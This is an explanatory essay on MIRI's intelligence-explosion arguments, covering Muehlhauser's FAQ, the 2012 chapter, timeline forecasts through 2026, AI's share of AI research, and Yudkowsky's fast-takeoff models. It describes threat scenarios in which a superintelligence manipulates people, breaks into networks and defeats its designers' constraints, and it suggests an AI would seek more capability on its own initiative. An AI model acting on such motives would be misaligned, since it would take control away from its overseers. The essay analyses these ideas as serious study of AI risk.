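# Muehlhauser's Intelligence Explosion FAQ and MIRI's case for rapid takeoff

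## The FAQ, the 2012 chapter and the terms they use

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI that is good at designing AI builds a better version, which builds a better one still, until machines are far more capable than any person. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued in print that a machine better than every human at every intellectual activity could design machines better than itself, since designing machines is one such activity. Human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

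Much of the later work on Good's idea came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director, wrote its online introduction for newcomers, the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, also wrote a more careful treatment for academic readers, the 2012 book chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". The FAQ and the chapter make much the same case, but they differ in how much they assume and in how they define intelligence.

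### The FAQ

The page was originally called the "Singularity FAQ", and Muehlhauser announced it in a post of the same name on the discussion site LessWrong. It must have gone up in the first seven months of 2011. The institute listed it among its recent achievements in a fundraising appeal on 22 July, *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011). The FAQ cites a newspaper report of 17 February 2011 about IBM's Watson computer winning the quiz show Jeopardy!, so it went up no earlier than that date unless Muehlhauser added the reference during one of several rounds of revision.

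In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalls arguing that the Singularity Institute would spend less time on the same questions if it published short, well-referenced answers to them. The FAQ has 22 questions and 62 references. It also expressed the institute's own view, since the letter that opens the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) makes the self-improvement argument in nearly the same words.

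From the start, people used the word "singularity" for several different things. Skeptical Science's *Singularity 101*, a blog post from the time, preserves the FAQ's original opening, in which Muehlhauser separated three ideas: the intelligence explosion; an "event horizon", a point past which humans can no longer predict the future because minds unlike theirs are shaping it; and accelerating change, the claim that technological progress feeds on itself and keeps getting faster. Muehlhauser limited the FAQ to the intelligence explosion, but a LessWrong reader noticed that its list of forecasts put Ray Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 next to Eliezer Yudkowsky's for 2060, although the two men were predicting different events. Muehlhauser agreed and changed the text.

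Singularity University bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012. The following month, MIRI (2013) explained that the institute had agreed to drop "Singularity" from its own name so that people would not confuse the two brands. The word also disappeared from the FAQ's title. According to a note at the foot of the page, which was last modified in November 2015, the text is current only to 2013 and may not represent the views of MIRI or Muehlhauser. The FAQ is best read as a record of what the institute told the public in its early years.

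The FAQ has four parts. The first, on basics, has a single question and consists mostly of Good's argument. The second has nine questions on likelihood, and the third has three on consequences. The fourth and longest has nine on Friendly AI, which was MIRI's name for AI that stays good for humanity after an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser's quotation from Good stops just before Good's condition that the machine be docile, though most of the page is about that condition.

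Early readers found the FAQ unclear in places and overconfident in others. One thought it still assumed too much knowledge, since many of its likely readers would not know that a computer could in principle run a simulated brain faster than a biological one. Muehlhauser added a parenthesis explaining that circuits communicate much faster than neurons. Others objected to predictions stated as certain. Muehlhauser first wrote that an AI built to minimize human suffering "would" simply kill all humans, and the current FAQ has "might" instead.

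The hedging is still uneven, with much less of it applied to what follows an intelligence explosion than to whether one happens. People "may one day" design a machine that is better than they are at designing AI, and the feedback loop "could" continue. The wording is firmer about superintelligence itself, which would be able to break into networks, invent nanotechnology and manipulate people, all faster than humans could respond. Any constraints its designers placed on top of its goals are "nearly certain to fail".

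### The chapter

The chapter grew out of *The Intelligence Explosion*, a January 2011 extended abstract with almost the same title, by Salamon and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Muehlhauser was not yet involved. Salamon and Bostrom set out to state which assumptions make an intelligence explosion plausible, what evidence supports them and why the question matters. They wrote that their case did not depend on any particular model of technological change, or on whether Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would continue.

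Salamon and Bostrom looked at the history of economic growth. By their figures, humanity in early prehistory needed about a million years to add enough productive capacity to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after the invention of farming, it needed two centuries. The modern world economy adds that much every ninety minutes. They did not extend this curve into the future. They concluded only that innovation may not keep its present pace, with new technologies taking years or decades to improve, after machines start doing the innovating.

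By December 2011 Muehlhauser was posting pieces of a new text on LessWrong under the username lukeprog. The first piece, *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (2011), opened with the statement that humans may create human-level AI in this century. One commenter replied, "This sentence says so little." A full version went to peer review, and a preprint was online by 31 March 2012. The finished chapter is in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a Springer volume, where a reply by the economist Robin Hanson directly follows it.

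Muehlhauser and Salamon defend three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that humans will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

None of these is a prediction that the event will happen, and the second is conditional on the first. "Substantial" and "good" are vague enough that a reader could accept both claims and still think an intelligence explosion this century is less likely than not. For example, if the first has a 60% chance and the second has a 60% chance given the first, the chance of both is 36%. When Muehlhauser posted *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* for comment, a reader asked for a probability distribution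 over dates instead of phrases like "a significant probability". A newcomer to the subject could not see how the preceding evidence supported even that phrase.

The chapter assumes less than the FAQ. Muehlhauser and Salamon do not assume that Moore's law will continue, that technological trends are exponential, or that AI progress will speed up rather than slow down. The best-known case for a singularity, which Eden and colleagues call the Argument from Acceleration, does depend on a continuing trend. It holds that technology has long been accelerating, that there is good reason to expect several more decades of acceleration, and that a radical break will follow. Its proponents have to answer critics who think that exponential curves flatten into S-curves. The same book includes such critics, among them Theodore Modis in "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", as well as a chapter by Alessio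 Plebe and Pietro Perconti on "The Slowdown Hypothesis". Muehlhauser and Salamon can accept much of what these authors say because they base their case on what they call convergent outcomes, results that many different paths lead to, so that the failure of any one path matters less.

Muehlhauser relies more on AI's record of progress in the FAQ, which opens with a list of machine successes: a 1956 program that found a neater proof of one theorem than Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had, the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, Watson in 2011, and a robot called Adam that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast. The list introduces the subject well but is weaker as evidence, since success at chess and quiz shows might be a poor guide to success at designing AI.

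Without the trend lines, the chapter has much less to say about timing. Salamon and Bostrom were bolder in the 2011 abstract, where they thought that the scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) were comparatively few, "although non-negligible". In the chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon decline to discuss how fast takeoff would be. MIRI's full argument for a rapid takeoff came a year later in a separate report by Yudkowsky.

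### What "intelligence" means

For the FAQ, Muehlhauser borrowed a definition from the AI researcher Shane Legg: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Muehlhauser concedes that this is a bit vague. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had given it a mathematical form, in which the intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

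The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The formula takes into account only the agent's expected reward, not its inner workings, so the agent could be a brain, a computer or an enormous lookup table.

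The formula also leaves out the computing resources an agent needs. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score, but Muehlhauser notes in the FAQ that running it would take more computing power than all the matter in the universe could provide.

Muehlhauser and Salamon put the cost in. In the chapter they follow Yudkowsky in treating intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization:

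intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

Optimization power is an agent's ability to steer the world toward outcomes it prefers, across many kinds of problem. Intelligence is optimization power relative to the resources used. By this definition, if two programs find the same winning chess move, the one that examines a hundred positions is more intelligent than the one that examines a billion. AIXI ranks highest on optimization power alone but lowest on intelligence, because it needs infinite computation.

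LessWrong readers of the draft quickly objected to dividing achievement by resources used. Bacteria achieve very little, but they also use very little, so they might come out "smarter" than humans. A more serious problem for the argument is that an AI that doubled both its hardware and its achievements would be no more intelligent, although the ability to add hardware is arguably a machine's biggest advantage over a brain. One reader proposed separating internal resources, such as a larger brain, from external ones, such as a larger bank account, and measuring how well an agent does when the actions open to it are held constant. A rich person who solves a puzzle by bribing the examiner has more options than a poor person who works it out, but is not more intelligent. Another reader doubted that internal and external resources could be clearly separated, and asked whether a person's hands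 are an external resource for the brain.

The simplest proposed fix was to say that extra hardware gives an AI more optimization power, without using the word "intelligence". That seems right. An AI described as "improving its intelligence" might be finding better methods or acquiring more computers. Both make it more powerful, but they face different obstacles, and only better methods count as a gain in intelligence under the chapter's definition.

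In the chapter, human-level AI means systems that match or exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest, so even a very strong chess program does not qualify. For superintelligence, Muehlhauser uses Bostrom's definition in the FAQ, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science.

Whole brain emulation, one possible route to such machines, means copying all the cells and connections of a particular human brain into software and running the result. This might work even if nobody ever discovers the principles behind general intelligence. An emulation would start out no smarter than the person it came from, but it could run faster, and its owners could make copies to work on many problems in parallel. Muehlhauser supposes a speed a million times normal and writes that the emulation could then do more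 thinking in one second than a human does in 31 years. That is too high by a factor of about a thousand, since a million seconds is about eleven and a half days. The 31 perhaps comes from the roughly 31 seconds the emulation would need for one year of thought. His argument still holds with the corrected figure, because eleven days of thinking every second is a great deal.

### Searle, Block, Dreyfus and Penrose

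Both definitions depend only on what an agent achieves, so some famous objections to AI have little force against them. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them, so Searle argued that running the right program is not enough for understanding. Ned Block imagined a machine that could carry on any conversation by looking up stored replies, and denied that it would have any intelligence.

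Muehlhauser replies that an intelligence explosion requires machines that solve problems better than humans do across a wide variety of unpredictable environments, and does not depend on consciousness or any other property of mind. If the occupant of Searle's room could design a better computer chip by following the rulebook, the chip would work just as well. This seems to answer Searle, whose argument is not about the machine's behavior. Block's lookup table is a harder case for the FAQ because it would pass a test based only on performance. The chapter's definition handles it better, since a table of every sensible reply to every possible conversation would be astronomically large, and dividing by resources leaves it with almost no intelligence.

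Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued instead that humans can do things computers cannot. Dreyfus held that skilled human behavior rests on bodily know-how and a sense of context that no set of explicit rules can capture. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematicians can see the truth of statements beyond the reach of any fixed algorithm, and that the brain must therefore use physics that no computer can simulate. These objections still apply when intelligence is defined by achievement, because they are about what computers can achieve. Muehlhauser replies that an intelligence explosion does not require the AI to be a classical computational system. If brains use exotic physics, engineers might one day build machines that use it too.

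That keeps the possibility open but somewhat weakens the case for a rapid rise. Salamon and Bostrom expected AI to improve quickly largely because software is easy to copy, edit and move to faster hardware. A device built around Penrose's unknown physics might allow none of this. The reply to Dreyfus weakens the case less, because his arguments apply most strongly to programs made of hand-written rules, not to systems that learn their skills from examples.

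Muehlhauser also mentions skeptics who have no specific objection but expect hidden obstacles to slow or stop progress for centuries. He says a nuclear war, an asteroid or a stable global dictatorship could end the research first, and the FAQ doesn't rebut any of these possibilities.

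## When human-level AI would arrive and how it would improve itself

### The forecasts in the FAQ

Even people who expected no such obstacle disagreed by decades about when human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser collected their forecasts in the FAQ on MIRI's site. Kurzweil expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2030, and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected them to pass it "well before 2050". Rodney Brooks, who ran the robot maker iRobot, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought an intelligence explosion was possible but unlikely in this century. The philosopher David Chalmers thought one was more likely than not by 2100. Michael Nielsen, an expert on quantum computing, put the chance by 2100 between 0.2% and about 70%, a range too wide to help much with planning.

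The FAQ also has four surveys:

| Group | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 26 contributors to reports on emerging technologies, 2005 | Human-level AI | Median 2085 |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | Human-level AI | 41% said never |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | Superintelligence, given massive new funding | 50% by 2045, 90% by 2100 (medians) |
| Oxford conference on intelligence, 2011 | Human-level AI | 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 (medians) |

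The AGI-09 respondents answered a different question from the others, about a later milestone and with a generous assumption about funding. Muehlhauser also warns that people who attend a conference on artificial general intelligence are self-selected for thinking it might come soon. AI@50, which marked the field's fiftieth anniversary, drew a different crowd. The conferences were only three years apart, so their answers probably differ more because of who attended than because of anything researchers learned in between.

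### Tossing a coin once a year

In the 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon put little trust in expert forecasts of this kind. One alternative they offer is a deliberately crude model. Suppose someone has tossed a weighted coin every year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and human-level AI arrives the first time the coin lands heads. Nobody knows how the coin is weighted. By the end of 2012 it had landed tails 56 times in a row.

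If the chance of heads were 90% a year, the probability of 56 tails would be 0.1^56, or 10^−56. At 10% a year it would be 0.9^56, about 0.3%. At 1% a year it would be about 57%, and at one in a million it would be nearly 100%. The long run of failures is strong evidence against any view on which AI was always likely to arrive within a few years. It is almost no help in deciding whether to expect a wait of a century or a million years, since the failures are less than twice as likely if the wait is a million years.

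Getting a probability for 2100 out of the model takes a prior, meaning a view about the coin's weighting before the first toss, and Muehlhauser and Salamon do not supply one. The simplest choice treats every weighting p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of 88 more tails, from 2013 to 2100, is then

∫(1 − p)^144 dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^56 dp = (1/145) ÷ (1/57) = 57/145 ≈ 39%

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. That leaves about a 61% chance of human-level AI by 2100. But the figure depends a good deal on the prior. Statisticians often use another one for this sort of problem, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, and it gives about 38%.

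A worse problem is that the model ignores progress in AI. It counts each year without human-level AI as one more tail, whether that year's best machines could barely label photographs or could write most of a software company's code. Rerunning the uniform version at the end of 2026, after 70 tails, lowers the chance of human-level AI by 2100 from 61% to 51%, even though those were the fourteen years in which AI improved most. The model was a reasonable check on overconfidence in 2012, but nobody should use it for a forecast now.

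It also leaves out factors that might change the odds from year to year, several of which Muehlhauser and Salamon list separately. Progress in AI could slow down if Moore's law ends, researchers use up the easy discoveries, society collapses, or people decide not to build it. It could speed up with more hardware, better algorithms, bigger datasets, progress in neuroscience, a growing number of scientists, and the rewards for whoever gets there first. They illustrate better algorithms with chess. Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play at Garry Kasparov's level in 1997, and six years later Deep Junior did it with a hundredth of that. They concluded that it would be a mistake to be 90% confident either that human-level AI will arrive this century or that it won't.

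### Muehlhauser's 2015 estimate

By 2015 Muehlhauser was working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He wrote *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) there, and his answer to the question in the title was "Very little."

The only survey Muehlhauser thought free of obvious selection problems was Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists. Their median answers were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, but the standard deviation of the 50% date was 110 years. Forecasts based on computing trends pointed to roughly the same decades. He gave them very little weight, partly because estimates of how much computation a brain does differ by many orders of magnitude. The agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because many of the scientists had probably read Kurzweil and Moravec. He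 also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to place it 10 to 50 years away, and the median forecast did seem to have moved about a year later with each passing year.

Muehlhauser's own 70% interval for the arrival of human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years, or roughly 2025 to 2135. He called it unstable and said that if he forgot the figure and someone asked him again, he might well answer 15 to 90. He also wrote that he could "confidently predict" no human-level AI within ten years. That fits a bit awkwardly with his interval, which leaves a 30% chance of arrival outside it. If half of that lies on the early side, he was giving a 15% chance to human-level AI within ten years.

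The ten years ended in October 2025, and he was right. He had defined human-level AI as a machine that could do 95% of the occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list at least as well as the median worker, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. The list includes roofers, cooks and nursing assistants, and no machine could do their jobs in October 2025 or can do them as of December 2026.

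That makes the prediction safer than it sounds, because slow progress in robotics was enough to make it correct. For people worried about losing control of AI, Muehlhauser himself suggested a different test, which asks when a machine could match the 90th-percentile worker, at any cost, in each of several occupations such as AI research, computer security and negotiation. His prediction passes this test too. As late as February 2026, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Six months later the estimate was 26%, so he was right by a much smaller margin on this test.

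### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, gave 2047.

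These dates are conditional on the event happening at all. The panel gave it an 80% chance of ever happening and, if it does, a 50% chance of coming by 2050. Multiplying the two gives 40%, so the panel as a whole did not think it more likely than not by 2050. The overall chance would pass 50% somewhere in the late 2050s, if medians can be combined this way.

The median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2050 at Oxford in 2011, among the most-cited scientists a few years later, and on this panel in 2026. The definitions differ, so the agreement may be partly chance. Still, with the date unchanged, the expected wait has shrunk from 39 years in 2011 to 24 in 2026.

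Other forecasters expect a much shorter wait than 24 years. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Only three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

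Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on automation gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Much of the data comes from one company, which makes the agreement between these dates weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected other people's reactions to the same assessment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but many others remain skeptical.

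The two sets of forecasts are more than twenty years apart, partly because the panel answered six months before METR published and partly because they define the milestone differently. An AI could take over AI research well before it beats the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and teachers at an affordable price. The panel's side also has the worse track record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, experts had done better but were still too slow, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The panel's own short-range forecasts show the same tendency. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to finish software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability.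 A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Eighteen months is a short track record, and accuracy about benchmarks doesn't guarantee accuracy about every office job in the economy. Still, 2050 now looks late as a central estimate, while 2027 relies heavily on a trend that is less than a year old. Muehlhauser and Salamon needed only a much weaker claim, that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. The more cautious of these two groups puts the chance of something close to that at 80%.

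### What software has that brains lack

A machine that merely equaled humans would already have some large advantages over them. Muehlhauser and Salamon start with the hardware advantages of size and speed. The human brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons and cannot have many more, because it must fit in the skull and the body must supply its energy, whereas a machine's "brain" could fill a warehouse. Nerve fibers carry signals at no more than about 75 meters per second, while electronic signals travel millions of times faster. Neurons also fire so slowly that the brain cannot quickly do anything that takes more than about 100 steps in sequence, so it does a great deal in parallel.

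Copying may matter more than either. Each human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. The first AI researcher would also take years to develop, but making another would take only as long as copying a file. Copies could also work together unusually well if they shared the same goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon call such a group a "copy clan." They point out that a person paid a hundred times as much cannot work a hundred times the hours, but a copy clan could by buying more hardware, provided the work can be split up.

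The last advantage is that programmers can change software, test it and undo the change, which no one can do with a human brain.

These advantages have held up unevenly. Copying is now routine. Anthropic, for example, analyzed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents from August 2026 alone. Editing has been harder than it sounded in 2012. Today's leading models are neural networks, which store what they know in enormous numbers of numerical settings that training adjusts automatically. Engineers can copy those settings perfectly and retrain them, but neither they nor the model can open the file, find the part responsible for bad chess and rewrite it.

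### The loop

The feedback loop starts once humans build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI and someone puts it to work on the next one. Muehlhauser and Salamon think the AI would have its own reason to take part, since greater ability helps with almost any goal, but the loop would work just as well if its owners told it to take part. How much the AI improves in each round depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a mind gets by using its ability to improve itself.

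In the FAQ, Muehlhauser describes self-improvement as something like a program rewriting its own code. One path to general AI he lists is a "seed AI" that starts below human level and improves itself from there, and his example of a self-improving program is Eurisko, which worked only in a limited domain. In the chapter, he and Salamon use "self" more broadly, so that an AI also improves itself when it builds a successor. The broader sense now looks like the better description, because Claude doesn't rewrite itself but does help Anthropic's staff write the code and run the experiments for the next model. So the self-improvement loop does not need a machine that understands its own workings, which matters because neural networks are hard to edit.

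Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, objected that mathematics may limit how far an AI can improve itself. For some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, a computer can easily check certain claims about an answer, but nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists for a very large class of these problems, a conjecture known as P≠NP. If they are right, the time needed to solve the worst cases exactly grows extremely fast as the problems get larger, and greater intelligence cannot change that. An AI that kept improving would eventually run into problems like these.

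Muehlhauser and Salamon reply that their argument requires only an AI much better than humans, not one that can solve every hard problem efficiently, and that humans face the same mathematical limits. This seems right as far as it goes. P≠NP concerns worst cases and exact answers, and delivery companies plan good routes every day without solving the worst cases or finding exact answers. An AI designing a better AI likewise needs only a design that beats the last one. The remaining worry is that each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, and P≠NP doesn't settle whether that is true for AI design.

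### How much of AI research AI does

The loop also doesn't have to wait for a machine that can do everything. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon explain why partial automation might look unimpressive for a long time and then matter enormously. Suppose a new model takes a team 100 days of work, and AI can do a share f of that work almost instantly. The team still has to do the rest, so the job takes 100 × (1 − f) days, and the speed-up is

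1 ÷ (1 − f)

Raising the automated share of the work from 50% to 51% increases the speed-up from 2.00 to 2.04, a change too small to notice, while raising it from 98% to 99% increases the speed-up from 50 to 100. At 100%, the pace depends only on the machines.

The tenfold speed-up depends on the AI doing its share of the work almost instantly. If the AI is only five times as fast as people, automating 90% of the work gives a speed-up of about 3.6. Experiments also take computer time no matter who designs them. If 50 of the 100 days are spent waiting for training runs, and nothing shortens those runs, the speed-up cannot exceed 2.

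Under that formula, the figures from AI companies look puzzling. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*), and The Decoder has reported over 90%. If those shares were f, Anthropic's research should have been running at 5 or 10 times its normal speed. But in August the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster and that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The contrast was sharper at Google DeepMind in October, when AI was writing most of its production code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists as its first finding on the subject that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development.

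The explanation is that share of code is a poor proxy for f. Researchers don't only write code; they also decide what to try, wait for results and interpret them. If coding used to take 30% of their time, automating all of it would speed up their work by a factor of about 1.4. The count also includes code that nobody would have written by hand. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and Claude adds another 900, the AI share is 90% but the engineer hasn't saved any time. People also still have to direct and check the AI's work. The second finding in Google's report was that some components of AI research and development were being automated but humans remained involved.

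Forecasters have started to use other measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer "coding uplift", or how much faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. This measure is more relevant to how AI would improve itself, but engineers still have to wait for computers, so doubling their speed does not double the speed of research.

Anthropic's 26% comes closer still, because it covers research tasks of all kinds. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, sorted them into categories, and graded each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, and none of the work was fully autonomous. Taken as f, 26% would give a speed-up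 of about 1.35. The true effect could be larger, since collaboration also saves time, or smaller, since supervision takes time. Claude also did the grading, which is a reason for some caution.

Choosing what to do next may be the hardest part of research to hand over to AI. Anthropic has tested whether Claude can pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

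DeepMind's account has changed too. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the October finding unless things changed quickly or he was using the term more loosely. The second seems more likely, as the article describes AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. In that looser sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening, with people involved in the process.

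Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the earlier ones. By Muehlhauser and Salamon's arithmetic, the tasks left to humans limit the speedup, so a lab that got stuck at 90% automation would never go more than ten times faster, however good its AI became at the automated tasks.

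## Why MIRI expected a fast takeoff, and the objections

An AI that improves AI could do so quickly or slowly. In the FAQ, Muehlhauser writes that machines would "quickly" surpass humans but gives no rate. The 2012 chapter also leaves the speed open, as well as whether a takeoff would be local, meaning that one project outgrows the rest of the world. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) takes up both questions. MIRI's announcement, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), described the 93-page report as explaining an open problem, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have solved it.

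### Fermi's reactor and three scenarios

Yudkowsky begins with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Such a reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

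The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. The prompt neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow without the late ones. If prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on k.

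For AI, k is the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before its next improvement would improve slowly, like a reactor that depends on delayed neutrons. If it can improve by rewriting its code or renting more computers, each round of improvement could be very short. Yudkowsky says this is not an argument by analogy, since an AI, unlike uranium, might look for ways around an obstacle.

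He then describes three scenarios. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each gain in performance takes exponentially more work. Suppose an AI invests 1,000 units of work and gets back the natural logarithm of that, 6.9 units. Reinvesting those 6.9 units as well raises the return only to 6.91, and further rounds add almost nothing.

In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AIs do a growing share of the world's work and growth speeds up everywhere, but each AI contributes only a small part of the total.

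In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds of self-improvement are short. By the time one AI has used up the quick gains from better code and more hardware, it can predict the structure of proteins. It orders custom proteins by email, uses them to build molecular machines, and uses those to build faster computers. Even Yudkowsky's scenario is not always fast, since he thought the period before superintelligence might last years, months, days or seconds.

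In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction, which is one step in that story. But AlphaFold was a specialized program designed by people, and molecular factories did not follow. This doesn't refute the scenario, but it suggests that going from solving a scientific problem to transforming the physical world takes longer than the story implies.

### The argument from evolution

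Yudkowsky found evidence for several different growth curves and concluded that no single law covers them all. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only steady gains in its rating. But Intel's chips were improving exponentially, and faster than its research spending was rising. The number of scientific papers was also growing exponentially, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

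His main evidence for high returns is human evolution. If each improvement in the brain had taken ten times as much evolution as the last, the later steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But by his figures, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took only 1.8 million to evolve into modern humans.

Brain size supports the same conclusion. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth much, evolution should have favored smaller brains with more efficient wiring, which could do the same thinking with less energy. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better wiring must have made a larger brain more worthwhile, at least for most of that period.

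An AI, however, could use each gain in ability to find the next one, whereas *Homo erectus* played no part in designing *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Moore's law. Suppose researchers working at a constant speed double computing speed every 18 months, and then the researchers start running on the computers. After the first 18-month doubling, the next takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36 months however many doublings there are. He doesn't believe the exact figure, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than raw speed. But he thinks that if constant outside effort produced steady progress, a mind improving itself should accelerate.

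Yudkowsky therefore expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into rapid growth, with only a narrow range in between. Current AI seems to be in that range, since it speeds up research but still needs people. Yudkowsky allowed for such systems, and thought they would be moving steadily toward the breakthrough.

### A simple model of the loop

A small model, which is only an illustration and not Yudkowsky's own, makes clear how much the argument assumes. Let P be all the effort that has gone into improving an AI so far, and let its ability I depend on that effort:

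I = P^b

If b is 1, doubling the total effort doubles ability. If b is below 1 there are diminishing returns, and if it is above 1 there are increasing returns. Now let the AI supply all the effort itself, at a rate equal to its ability:

dP/dt = I = P^b

Starting from P = 1, the solutions are

- for b = 1, I = e^t, which is exponential growth;
- for any other b, I = (1 − (b − 1)t)^(−b/(b − 1)).

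When b is below 1, the second formula gives polynomial growth, which continues forever but at a falling percentage rate. When b is above 1, ability becomes infinite at time t = 1/(b − 1). No real machine could become infinitely capable, so this result means only that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

| b | Ability at t = 5 | Ability at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
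| 0.9 | 38 | 512 |
| 1 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2,048 | Infinite |

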